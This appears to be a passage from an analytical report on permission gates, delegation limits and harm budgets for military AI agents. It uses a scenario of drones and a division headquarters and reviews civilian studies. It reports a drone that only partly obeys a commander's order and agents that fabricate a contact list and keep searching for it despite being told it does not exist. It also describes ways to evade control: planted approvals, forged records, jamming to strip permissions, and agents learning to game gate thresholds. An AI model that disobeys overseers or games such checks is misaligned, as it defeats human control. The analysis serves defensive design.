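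| n₆: share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control Quality Score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept it, which lowers n₃, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and then moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. At minute 28 the score reaches 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission for any irreversible action. At minute 33 the commander resets the third drone's contested beliefs and the software rebuilds them from verified sources, which raises the score to 0.71. After a scheduled check at minute 45, the score is 0.86 and normal operations resume.

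Taking the minimum did not capture the compound effect of the false belief and the half-obeyed order, although Sahoo writes that it did. The score at minute 28 is 0.58 because n₃, the lowest measure, is 0.58. The score would be the same if the third drone had obeyed fully and n₂ had stayed at 0.90. Multiplying the six measures would reflect the second failure, since the product is 0.20 with it and 0.27 without it. But six healthy measures of 0.9 would then multiply to 0.53 and restrict the agents for no reason. It would be simpler to keep the minimum and also show the commander how many measures have fallen.

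Two other figures need correcting. At minute 28, a drone that carries out 40% of a correction gets an n₂ of 0.67, because Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6. That is too high to trigger the n₂ alert, which is set at 0.6. But at the start and at minute 33, Sahoo uses the raw values, as if the target were 1. With that target, both n₂ and the score would have been 0.40 at minute 28, on the edge of minimal autonomy. The final score of 0.86 is also too high, because it requires every measure to be at least 0.86. At minute 33, n₄ was 0.71, and it can't rise by itself because it falls as effects accumulate. The commander would have had to grant a new allowance, which Sahoo never mentions. The example can still explain the idea, but its thresholds shouldn't be used as the basis for a real system.

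A deeper problem with n₃ is that it falls whenever agents disagree with the operator, whoever is right. According to one of CNN's sources, a separate surveillance tool had picked up changes to the compound before the Minab strike, but they never reached the main database. An agent that insisted on such a finding would lower the score and lose permissions as a result. Restricting its actions during the dispute is reasonable, since the commander holds the authority. But resetting its beliefs could destroy the best evidence available, so the staff should examine the evidence and keep a copy before any reset.

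Sahoo's scheme uses the same thresholds to lower an agent's level and to raise it, and the drones in the scenario regain some freedom in the same step as the belief reset. A score that wavered between 0.59 and 0.61 would switch irreversible actions off and on repeatedly. Oktenli's asymmetry would be easy to add here. Agents could drop several levels at once but climb only one at a time, after the score had stayed clearly above the threshold for a set period.

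### Jamming as a way to disarm an agent

If agents lose permissions when their information gets worse, an enemy can take those permissions away by degrading the information. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and describes three ways to do it. An enemy can inject odd data to lower the score, fake evidence that a good sensor is compromised so that a reset wipes out true beliefs, or make healthy drones appear to misbehave so that the system isolates them. The score is the lowest of six measures, so the enemy needs to reduce only one of them.

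Oktenli answers that the enemy is already attacking sensors and links, and that leaving an agent its full permissions "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is right for the strike near the hospital, because a fires agent that can't tell where the launcher is should not request strikes on it, whoever caused the confusion. The answer is weaker for a battery defending soldiers, where removing permission may be what the enemy needs. Three measures can reduce the damage.

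The first is to decide before the mission which permissions an agent keeps in degraded conditions. A weapon that loses permission to engage can still navigate, sense, keep a track, relay data or return to a designated area. If jamming disrupts the division's satellite navigation, the fires agent loses permission to request strikes, but the surveillance agent keeps turning cameras and the allocation agent keeps moving repair companies. The enemy gains a pause in strikes, but the headquarters can still see. The remaining permissions have to be useful enough that the staff won't want to override the rule at the first sign of interference.

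Independent sources make it harder to remove permission. Oktenli suggests that some classes of target could stay eligible when several independent onboard sensors agree, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside. How the gate combines the sources matters as much as their number. As an invented example, suppose that three sources fail independently, jamming blocks each one 20% of the time, and a decoy has a 10% chance of fooling each working source.

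| The gate requires | Available during jamming | Chance that a decoy passes when nothing is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 10% |
| All three sources | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three sources protects best against decoys but lets the enemy switch off permission about half the time. Requiring any two protects better than a single source against both decoys and enemy attempts to switch off permission. The division could require all three for a launcher beside a hospital and any two for a rocket in flight. The advantage over a single source shrinks if the sources share a weakness, as when two cameras look through the same smoke.

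Sahoo also suggests concealing the thresholds and varying them randomly within approved ranges. This would help against an enemy who tries to keep a false track just good enough to pass. It would do little against plain jamming, which doesn't require knowing the exact threshold. If the waiting time varied between 20 and 60 seconds, one pulse every 20 seconds would defeat every value in that range. An enemy may also learn the limits by watching when weapons hold back or by capturing one. A random threshold also conflicts with Fatmi's requirement that a gate always give the same answer to the same inputs, unless the gate records each random value as an input. Investigators would need that record anyway to establish why an agent had lost its permission.

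If strike permission lapses repeatedly at regular intervals, such as six times in ten minutes, somebody is probably causing it, and the gate should alert an officer to that. The officer can look for the jammer, switch to other sensors or make the decision without the agent.

### Gears and governance states

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026), a civilian scheme from July 2026, divides permissions more finely. Each agent has five gears, including observing, suggesting, planning and executing, and its current gear determines what it may do. Four governance states above the gears, named Stable, Meta-cognitive, Assisted and Regulated, describe how far the system as a whole can be left to itself. These states come from an earlier paper, *Intelligence as Managed Autonomy*, which argues that an agent should notice when its reasoning has become unreliable, suspend it, try to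 recover and, if that fails, give up control.

In the invented division, the fires agent could drop from the executing gear to the planning gear when its track degraded. It would still prepare strike requests for the officers but could not submit them. Each agent has its own gear, so the others need not lose permissions when one drone malfunctions. In Sahoo's scenario, all eight drones lost permission for irreversible actions after three had accepted false data. Restricting agents individually requires the software to identify the faulty one correctly, which Sahoo's third form of attack is designed to prevent.

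Ramaswamy and Wang tested their scheme on a simulated assembly cell of three robot arms over 10,000 episodes. They based the size of the faults on measurements of how robot arms lose accuracy, published by the American standards institute NIST. The scheme detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster. That baseline is easy to beat, and much of the gain may come from letting three robots check each other rather than from the gears. Ramaswamy and Wang also prove that, under stated assumptions, the system eventually stabilizes and the arms never collide. In a military system, an enemy would deliberately try to violate those assumptions, which is a different threat from worn joints.

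A system can also detect every anomaly and still restore permission too early. Oktenli's Modern War Institute articles give no test results on this, but Oktenli's research program includes a small ground vehicle, the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, built for experiments on sensor trust and recovery under contested conditions. Jamming the rover in a cycle of five seconds on and five seconds off would be an inexpensive way to compare the recovery rules.

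## What one agent may order or trigger in another

The rules for losing and regaining permission apply to each agent separately, but the agents in the invented headquarters also act on each other's output. The fires agent reads the sightings that the surveillance agent records, and both sometimes need a unit that only the allocation agent can move. An agent that lacks permission for an action may therefore cause it through an agent that has permission. All the experiments on this problem used civilian software. The military sources provide constructed scenarios and one design without a prototype.

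### Orders, requests and reports

In delegation, a person or agent passes a task to another agent, with some permission to carry it out. A cross-agent trigger is any output of one agent that causes another agent to act. Delegation is one way to trigger an agent, but a line in a shared database can also do it, even if its author passed on no task or permission.

| Message | Example | Permission the receiver uses |
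|---|---|---|
| Order | The allocation agent assigns the surveillance agent to check a road for the repair company | What the sender passes on, within the receiver's own limits |
| Request | The fires agent asks the surveillance agent for a second look at a vehicle | The receiver's own, and it may refuse |
| Report | The surveillance agent records a rocket launcher at a grid reference | The receiver's own, if it acts at all |

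Only people hold authority, so an agent's order is valid only if a person has authorized the agent to give it.

A language model receives orders, requests and reports all as text, and a report that ends with "needs immediate action" reads much like an order. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. A retrieved document may supply facts, and a trusted directory may identify a file's recipient, but neither can approve sending the file. In the division, ordinary software should therefore label each message as an order, request or report before a model reads it.

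In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), full delegation lets the receiver act for the sender without constraints, while conditional delegation holds only in stated circumstances, such as within one sector. Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times the task can be passed on. Group delegation is valid only if several parties approve it.

According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), research on how agents divide up work has mostly studied when to delegate and to whom, and has largely left open which resources the receiving agent may use. Limits on those resources can disappear even when nobody attacks the system. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes how a goal survives every handoff while the limits on it weaken or drop out. Suppose the operations officer tells the allocation agent to find a safe road for the repair company without taking cameras off the east road.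 The allocation agent leaves out the limit and tells the surveillance agent to "check the western road with available drones". The surveillance agent follows that message and turns the east-road camera toward the western road.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked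 only the compiler's permission.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable key that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would have had to supply a key for the output file but had no key for the billing records. The compiler would have used its own key only to write the statistics.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the problem in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a user or agent and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

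(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

An example is an employee who may not open the salary database but gets the figures by asking an agent that may.

In the division, the surveillance agent may not request strikes, but the fires agent may. If the surveillance agent sends the message "request a strike on track 17", the situation matches Hardy's, and a gate can refuse because the sender lacks the permission. A report is harder to handle because the surveillance agent only records a launcher, without requesting anything, and the fires agent then prepares a strike request as part of its job. If the fires agent could act only on messages from senders that may request strikes, it couldn't act on reports from any sensor. Checking the sender's permission therefore can't determine whether to act on a report, and the staff have to judge the report as evidence.

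Agents built on language models are especially prone to this problem, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the government. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that can launch other agents may also create one with a permission that the first agent lacks. The report synthesizes existing research, mainly for civilian organizations, and includes no new experiments.

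### Knowing who sent a message and who authorized it

A gate can't check a sender's permission without knowing who the sender is. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, tied to a named person who answers for its configuration and behavior. They also advise against running agents under shared accounts or people's own logins. If two copies of the surveillance agent shared an account, investigators might never learn which one had reported the launcher.

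The gate should verify the requesting agent's identity cryptographically, because a displayed name doesn't prove who sent the request and can sway a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that choose among answers from four subagents with displayed identities. Even when the coordinating agent had consulted all four, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. These figures don't show how much of the gap the names caused. Still, it would be prudent to hide impressive labels such as "Division Intelligence" from the fires agent and let the gate use the identity.

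The gate also needs a record of who authorized what. In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, this record travels with the task as a chain of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry and the maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that passes the task on adds a block that lists the sender, the receiver, the purpose and any narrower limits. The agent that finishes the work may add the result and its cost. Verification fails if any block widens the limits of an earlier one.

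Prakash ran 600 attacks of six types against the protocol, and it rejected all of them. Only the chained record caught excessive handoffs and attempts to evade the audit. The protocol's designer also chose the attacks, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. Checking added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes, which is trivial on an office network, but on a radio link that carries 2,400 bits per second, five handoffs of 380 bytes would take more than six seconds to send.

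### Permission that can only narrow

*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces many failures to subtasks that inherit more permission than they need and keep it too long. It proposes that each handoff may remove permissions but never add any. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarizes documents and should not inherit the right to change them. It describes narrowing permissions as a design idea that a few early sources share, and does not present it as settled.

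Common software often lacks this control. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegated permission in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and only partial limits in MCP's authorization rules. They then built a broker that issues a narrower credential at each handoff, and simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could reach all of these actions with its parent's full credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

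The 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks in the simulation, so the test shows that the limit held but not how narrow a real task would be. The broker also depends on verified identity. A stolen credential worked when the attacker could present the victim's identity too. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

An agent may be allowed to do a task without being allowed to delegate it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that an agent may be able to do a task but unable to judge whether another agent can, and suggests that an outside verifier approve such delegations. It also recommends revoking credentials along the whole delegation chain when an agent behaves suspiciously.

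Reid and colleagues want the shutdown of a supervising agent to shut down every agent it launched, with a time limit on each in case the signal never arrives. A headquarters would have to apply this carefully because the surveillance agent works for several officers, and stopping a task from the fires agent should not switch off the cameras. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme, VERA, that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains valid.

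### Fixed formats and call lists

Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. They recommend that agents send each other forms that software can check instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

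A sighting form for the division might contain the object, position, time, sensor, confidence and whether the agent observed or inferred the object. In a naval scenario by Richard and colleagues, an agent hands its observations and inferences to the next watch without separating them, so the relieving officer cannot tell how reliable the information is. They also warn that an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. For example, "possible launcher" might become "launcher" in one summary and "confirmed launcher" in the next.

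Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A required source field would have shown that the file had no source, but such a field cannot ensure that entries are true, because an agent can fill it in with false information.

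The staff can also limit which agents may contact each other, and for what. The division might use this list:

| Sender | To surveillance | To allocation | To fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance agent | | Reports | Reports |
| Allocation agent | Orders to check roads | | Nothing |
| Fires agent | Requests for a second look | Requests to clear a danger area | |

An agent should not do what a message says merely because the sender has the right to contact it. Zhou and Zhang note that one scheme, SAGA, authorizes contact separately from later requests.

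### A fresh check at the receiver

A permitted sender may request something wrong even in a genuine message, so the gate has to check the resulting action again when the receiver proposes it. This check also takes account of limits that have changed since the task began. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company halves its purchasing agent's spending limit during a negotiation.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a fresh check by the executing agent on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. A research agent gathered information, a validator approved or refused the action, and an executor carried it out on a database. The researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe action ran when there were no further checks, but none ran when the executor required a signed, single-use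 token and compared the action with a separate policy, even though the validator was still compromised.

Safin and colleagues next gave the attacker the signing key and tested each protection separately. The policy stopped every unsafe action, while the token stopped none. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". A surveillance agent's signature proves where a message came from but does not make a strike permissible. The policy's perfect score partly reflects an easy test, since their handwritten policy agreed with the correct answer on all 60 tasks. Rules of engagement would leave more cases where the correct answer is unclear.

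In another of the study's attacks, a document contained a fabricated approval. No unsafe action ran, even without the extra checks, but the forgery led the validator to block 49% of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed claims of earlier approval cut this to 7.4%. With the filter in place, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped all of them. An enemy who could not get a false strike approved might still delay real ones by planting obvious forgeries, so the staff should watch for sudden rises in refusals.

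### Two rules on a three-agent chain

Narrowing has an exact form. Let P₀ be what a person has permitted for a task, and let P₁ to Pₙ be the permissions of the agents that handle it in turn. The effective permission of the last agent is

Eₙ = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

An agent in a chain of delegation may do only what every permission set along the chain allows. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies this rule to resources, types of action and classes of data, and proves that what an agent can affect never grows along the chain. The proof also requires each agent to inherit the record of what the chain has already used up. Otherwise each new agent would start with a full allowance, and many agents together could exceed their collective limits.

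Suppose the operations officer tells the allocation agent to move the repair company west. The allocation agent orders the surveillance agent to check the road. The surveillance agent finds a rocket launcher beside the road, near the hospital, and orders the fires agent to clear the route.

| Action | Officer's grant | Allocation | Surveillance | Fires | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
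| Query the database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-aim a camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Move a repair unit | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Request a strike | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The fires agent may look up the launcher but may not request a strike as part of this task. This is right because the officer who sent mechanics down a road did not authorize an attack. The division's call list would also have blocked the order to the fires agent, but the intersection rule still blocks the strike request if the list is out of date.

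The rule is too strict when agents have different specialties. The fires agent has no camera permission, so it could not order a second look at a launcher, even though the surveillance agent routinely turns cameras. Giving the fires agent camera permission would solve this but widen what an enemy could do by compromising it. It is better to treat the second look as a request, which the surveillance agent carries out under its own standing rule. Similarly, limiting Hardy's compiler to the customer's permissions would have protected the billing records but also stopped it from writing its own statistics.

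Muruaga tested the rule in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and all gave the expected result. The whole system has five other kinds of check. Its task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's when it refused everything that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person gave those approvals.

Some harmful actions still fall within the permitted set. When Muruaga inserted attack commands directly, the attack succeeded in 18 of 609 runs, and in 14 of those it succeeded because it used the same type of action as the real task. On another benchmark, 60.4% of 510 attempts at direct harm got through, because each needed only one permitted action.

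The intersection rule is loosest with reports. If the surveillance agent only records the launcher, it delegates nothing. The fires agent starts a new task under the fires officer's grant, and the earlier limits no longer apply. The division could therefore add a rule that gives each trigger the highest consequence tier of anything it can set off:

T(x) = the highest of t(x), T(y₁), T(y₂), …

Here t(x) is the tier of message or action x by its direct effect, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the things it can set off. If the surveillance agent reports the launcher instead of giving an order, the same chain looks like this:

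| Step | Tier by direct effect | What it can set off | Tier under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to check the road | 2 | A sighting report | 4 |
| Report of a launcher | 1 | A strike request | 4 |
| Strike request near the hospital | 4 | A strike | 4 |

Read literally, the rule would require advance approval from two people to look down a road. If every agent could trigger every other, every message would be in the highest tier that any agent could reach. A short call list keeps more messages in low tiers by removing paths between agents.

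The staff could stop counting wherever a person must approve the next step. Two officers must approve the strike request, so the report would return to tier 1 and the order to tier 2. This rule is too loose if the officers, like the Patriot crew, see only what the mistaken system tells them. A sensible compromise is to stop counting only if the approving officer also sees evidence that did not come from the trigger, such as an image from another sensor. Otherwise, an intelligence officer should confirm the report first, as with any entry that labels something hostile.

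The highest-tier rule also doesn't cover paths that nobody has listed. For instance, the allocation agent might react to a drop in ammunition stocks even though no agent sent it a message. Reports that nothing is there are also easy to overlook. If a report of "no enemy in sight" is false, it could lead the allocation agent to withdraw the screening squadron, so the report should have the same tier as the withdrawal.

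### Coalition boundaries

In a coalition, nobody can change every agent and gate in the whole system, whereas one commander can do so within the division, at least in principle. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which several allies contribute agents, each with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authorization. A coalition agent combines their outputs, which arrive as plain-language summaries, and decisions pass through national chains of command.

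In the vignette "The buck stops at the boundary", another nation's system joins those of its allies. Although this adds only one system technically, it also changes who communicates with whom, without input from any national authority. The certified inventory of connections is immediately out of date, and the boundary that determined what each nation was answerable for has changed. The allies share a more consistent picture, but they find it harder to verify the information or oversee the system.

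Suppose the division's surveillance agent reports a launcher, the coalition agent summarizes the report, and an ally's fires agent prepares a strike by the ally's battery. The division's officers never see the strike request, and the ally's officers never see the surveillance image, so each side could reasonably believe the other had checked the target.

One answer is to let only reports and requests cross a national boundary. The receiving nation's gate then applies that nation's rules, and any approval comes from an officer in that nation's chain of command. For a shared asset such as a coalition drone, the allies could use group delegation, which requires each of them to approve a grant. But the drone would then sit idle whenever any one liaison officer was out of contact. A new national system should also stay disconnected until every nation has approved what its own agents may exchange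 with that system.

The choice of cryptography matters more between allies than inside one army. Some credentials rely on a shared secret, and Prakash notes that anyone who can verify such a credential could also forge one. With public-key signatures, an ally can check a credential without being able to produce one.

Fixed formats help less across a boundary because the parties may read the same field differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on July 3. In a coalition, "hostile" might mean "belongs to the enemy" in one system and "cleared for attack" in another. Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on definitions, that the shared network enforce the message formats, and that both agents restate the terms before they commit.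 Restating the coffee order would reveal the mismatch only if the agents spelled out the month and the unit.

An ally may also keep secret which sensor saw the launcher. Reid and colleagues suggest certificates that prove a claim without disclosing the details. For example, a certificate could prove that a buyer has sufficient funds without showing the balance. An ally could likewise certify that two independent sensors had seen the launcher, but the division would still rely on the ally's judgment that the sensors were independent. For investigations, each participant would sign a log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system would link the logs, although a signed log can still be false.

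The Brazilian proposal by Braga and colleagues covers an easier case, the navy, army and air force of one country. A single defense ministry can impose one identity system on all its services, so the proposal does not have to settle who may admit or expel a foreign agent. It requires every instruction to an agent to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, and agents must verify a partner's identity and integrity before exchanging information. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on agent networks without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time. For a prototype, they suggest LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI, frameworks in which Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits on delegated permission. The Brazilian forces would have to add those limits themselves if they used these frameworks.

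## Harm that builds up across many actions and many agents

A gate can check the sender, the permission and the consequence tier of every action and still miss harm that comes from the actions together. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer screens, defines the problem exactly. Let I be the task and o₁ to oₙ the pages the agent sees along the way:

harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false for every i

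harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

The task and each page are harmless on their own, but the agent harms the person it works for if it acts on all the pages. One page contains a fact about that person, another contains a fact about an object, and no page contains both.

One agent's small effects can accumulate. In the invented division, for example, the allocation agent might send the reconnaissance squadron's four platoons on separate errands until nobody is watching the front. Several agents can also take actions that make sense separately but conflict with each other, or react to each other in a chain that nobody can stop. All the experiments in this area used civilian software. The military sources provide formulas, one constructed scenario and a vignette, but no measurements.

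### Totals that nobody checks

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a conceptual paper that uses business examples to describe several ways a total can go unchecked. In the simplest, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the $100 limit, but together they cost $270, and no component adds them up.

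Sometimes a system checks the total, but too early. An insurer wants a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software reads a document that shows $210,000 and applies the rule correctly. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check and quotes a price without a manager's review.

The total can also shrink before it is checked. Another rule sends any application with three or more problems to a senior person, and this one starts with four. One component corrects an address, a second removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. Only one problem remains, so no senior person sees the application. Removing a true duplicate is harmless, but a judgment call like the third component's may not be. Together, components that are only allowed to tidy the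 file have decided who reviews it. If the division sent every strike with three or more doubts about the target to higher headquarters, its agents could reduce the count in the same way.

The purchases need a running total, the losses need a second check just before the quote, and the problems need a recount from the original documents. A recount is impossible if the components delete whatever they dismiss, so the division's agents should mark a doubt as resolved but leave it in the record.

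### A budget for hard-to-undo effects

Sahoo proposes a running total for military agents. An irreversibility budget caps the total of hard-to-undo effects an agent may cause before a person must authorize it again. Each tool call a has a score ι(a) from 0 to 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and sending a weapons release authorization scores 1. If aⱼ is the call the agent executed at step j, the amount used by step t is

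I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

The commander sets the budget, I_B, for each mission. When the running total, I_C(t), is ≥ I_B, the agent must pause and ask for new authorization. It must also present its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can step in before the budget runs out. Sahoo has the agent keep the running total, but the gate would be a safer place to keep it, since a faulty agent might also miscount.

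Many agents that each use a little can still do great damage together, so Sahoo adds a collective budget. For M agents, the amount used is

I_C^swarm(t) = I_C⁽¹⁾(t) + I_C⁽²⁾(t) + … + I_C⁽ᴹ⁾(t)

In the scenario with eight drones, each drone has a budget of 5.0 and the group has 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, but the group reaches its cap when the drones have used an average of 3.125 each. If five drones use their full budgets, the other three get nothing. Sahoo does not say how the drones should share what is left of the group budget. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a cap on the expected number of rule violations across a whole fleet, but lets each organization choose which tasks to stop when the fleet reaches it.

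A shared total works only if it is current. Suppose the drones have used 24.0 of the 25 allowed and all eight check the total at the same moment. Each has room for an action scored 0.5 and goes ahead, which brings the total to 28. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their own product, whose shared record updates with a delay and may miss violations when many agents act at once. The division could instead split the cap in advance and give each drone 3.125. This needs no communication during the mission, so it would still work under jamming, but a drone that needed more than its share could not use what another drone had left.

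### Repeated weapons releases

The budget handles grave actions badly. An agent with a budget of 5.0 can send four weapons release authorizations, scored 1.0 each, without reaching it. The formula counts only executed calls, so the total is still 4.0 when the agent proposes a fifth. If the software checks the total only after execution, the fifth runs too. The gate can prevent this by including the proposed call in the sum:

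hold a if I_C(t) + ι(a) ≥ I_B

This rule stops the fifth release but not the first four.

The rest of Sahoo's framework would intervene sooner, because the unused share of the budget is one of the measures in the Control Quality Score. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, the score falls below 0.6 and the software allows only reversible actions. With a budget of 5.0, this happens after the third release. In the drone scenario, the restriction also makes the group cap of 25 pointless if the score follows the drone with the least budget left, because it takes effect before the eight drones together have used much more than 16. Sahoo mentions neither effect, and a commander who set a budget of 5.0 might be surprised to lose most of it in the middle of a mission.

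A budget cannot replace consequence tiers, because it could still let three releases go ahead without review, and none should. In the division, a strike near a hospital needs approval from two people every time, however much budget remains. The budget is useful for lower-tier actions that run under standing rules. Suppose each move of a repair or supply unit scores 0.2 and the allocation agent has a budget of 1.0 for the night. Four moves run, and the gate holds the fifth, which would bring the total to 1.0, until the operations officer has reviewed all five together. Actions that a person has already approved should probably not count toward this budget, because its purpose is to bring in a person when nobody has reviewed the actions.

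### Does irreversibility add up?

The formula treats two actions scored 0.2 as equal to one scored 0.4, which is often wrong. Suppose two drones watch the east road. Turning one camera away does little harm, because the other still covers the road, but turning both away leaves the road unwatched. If each turn is scored 0.05, the sum is only 0.1, far less than the real loss. The sum can also be too high. If the enemy can locate a drone by its radio transmissions, the tenth transmission does less damage than the first, because the enemy already knows where the drone is.

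In the drone scenario, the unused share of the budget fell from 0.88 to 0.71 between minutes 23 and 28, which Sahoo attributes to one drone's repositioning and transmissions. With a total budget of 5.0, that is a drop of 0.85 in five minutes, almost as much as for a weapons release. These figures are only illustrative, but better calibration would not solve the problem, because moving a drone and killing people can't sensibly be measured on the same scale. Srivastava rejected a single scale for different kinds of harm for a similar reason.

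Separate budgets would work better. The division could cap the hours that a road goes unwatched, the number of units away from their positions and the number of shells fired. Each of these quantities can meaningfully be summed, and an officer can more easily judge whether 60 shells is too many than whether 3.7 points of irreversibility is too many.

### Rules over a whole trajectory

Totals ignore order and combination, which sometimes matter more than quantity. A trajectory rule takes account of the agent's whole sequence of steps. Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function:

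π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P the steps it has completed, s* the action it proposes next, and Σ a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. The result is the probability that s* would break the rule, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it treats a fifth request the same as the first.

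As with the automaton for legal reviews, the gate can store a few values and update them after every step.

| Kind of rule | Example for the division | What the gate must store |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No strike near a hospital without an earlier legal review | Whether an unused review is on file |
| Frequency | No more than two moves of screening platoons in six hours | The times of the last two moves |
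| Forbidden combination | Never turn both cameras away from the east road | Where each camera points |
| Information barrier | No message to an ally from an agent that has read national secrets | Which agents have read them, directly or through another agent |
| Origin | No strike on a position that comes from a single sensor | Which records each position came from |

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequency rule that flags the third use of a device within six hours. For example, if the uses come at hours 0, 2 and 5, the rule flags the last one. Applied to the screen, the rule would hold the third platoon's move and keep half the squadron in place. However, an agent that moved one platoon every seven hours would remove the whole screen in 21 hours without breaking the rule, so the division would also need a limit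 on how many platoons may be away at once.

An agent could find such gaps deliberately. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the gate's thresholds, but they call this assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn which sequences of actions pass. Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how a sequence might continue before permitting the next step, though if the simulation relies on a model, some of the model's errors could affect the gate's decisions.

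Software can also check a sequence of tool calls against trajectory rules while the model is still writing the next call, as Agent-C does in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). According to Xiao and colleagues, this requires control over each piece of text the model produces. A division that rents a model from a vendor may not have that control.

### What the tests found

Kekatos and colleagues tested trajectory rules on recordings rather than live agents. One set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can redirect an agent that handles email, banking and travel. Another contained 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking calls. Five general rules required prior approval for risky actions such as deletions and payments. They flagged 71.8% of the chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on an agent running GPT-4o, but also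 29.3% of that agent's runs without an attack.

These results are weak evidence for trajectory rules, because the recordings contained no timestamps and almost no approvals. Without that information, the rules flagged nearly every risky kind of action. A narrower banking rule used earlier account records, flagging a payment only if the recipient did not appear in them. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 harmless runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

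An attacker could defeat this rule with one planted line. When Kekatos and colleagues added text formatted like an account record, the attacker's account passed as a known one in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to accept only accounts returned by a lookup the agent had made, which stopped the attack without changing detection or false alarms. A fake sighting in a message could mislead the division's rule about the origin of target positions in the same way, so the gate should accept positions only from sensor queries in its own log.

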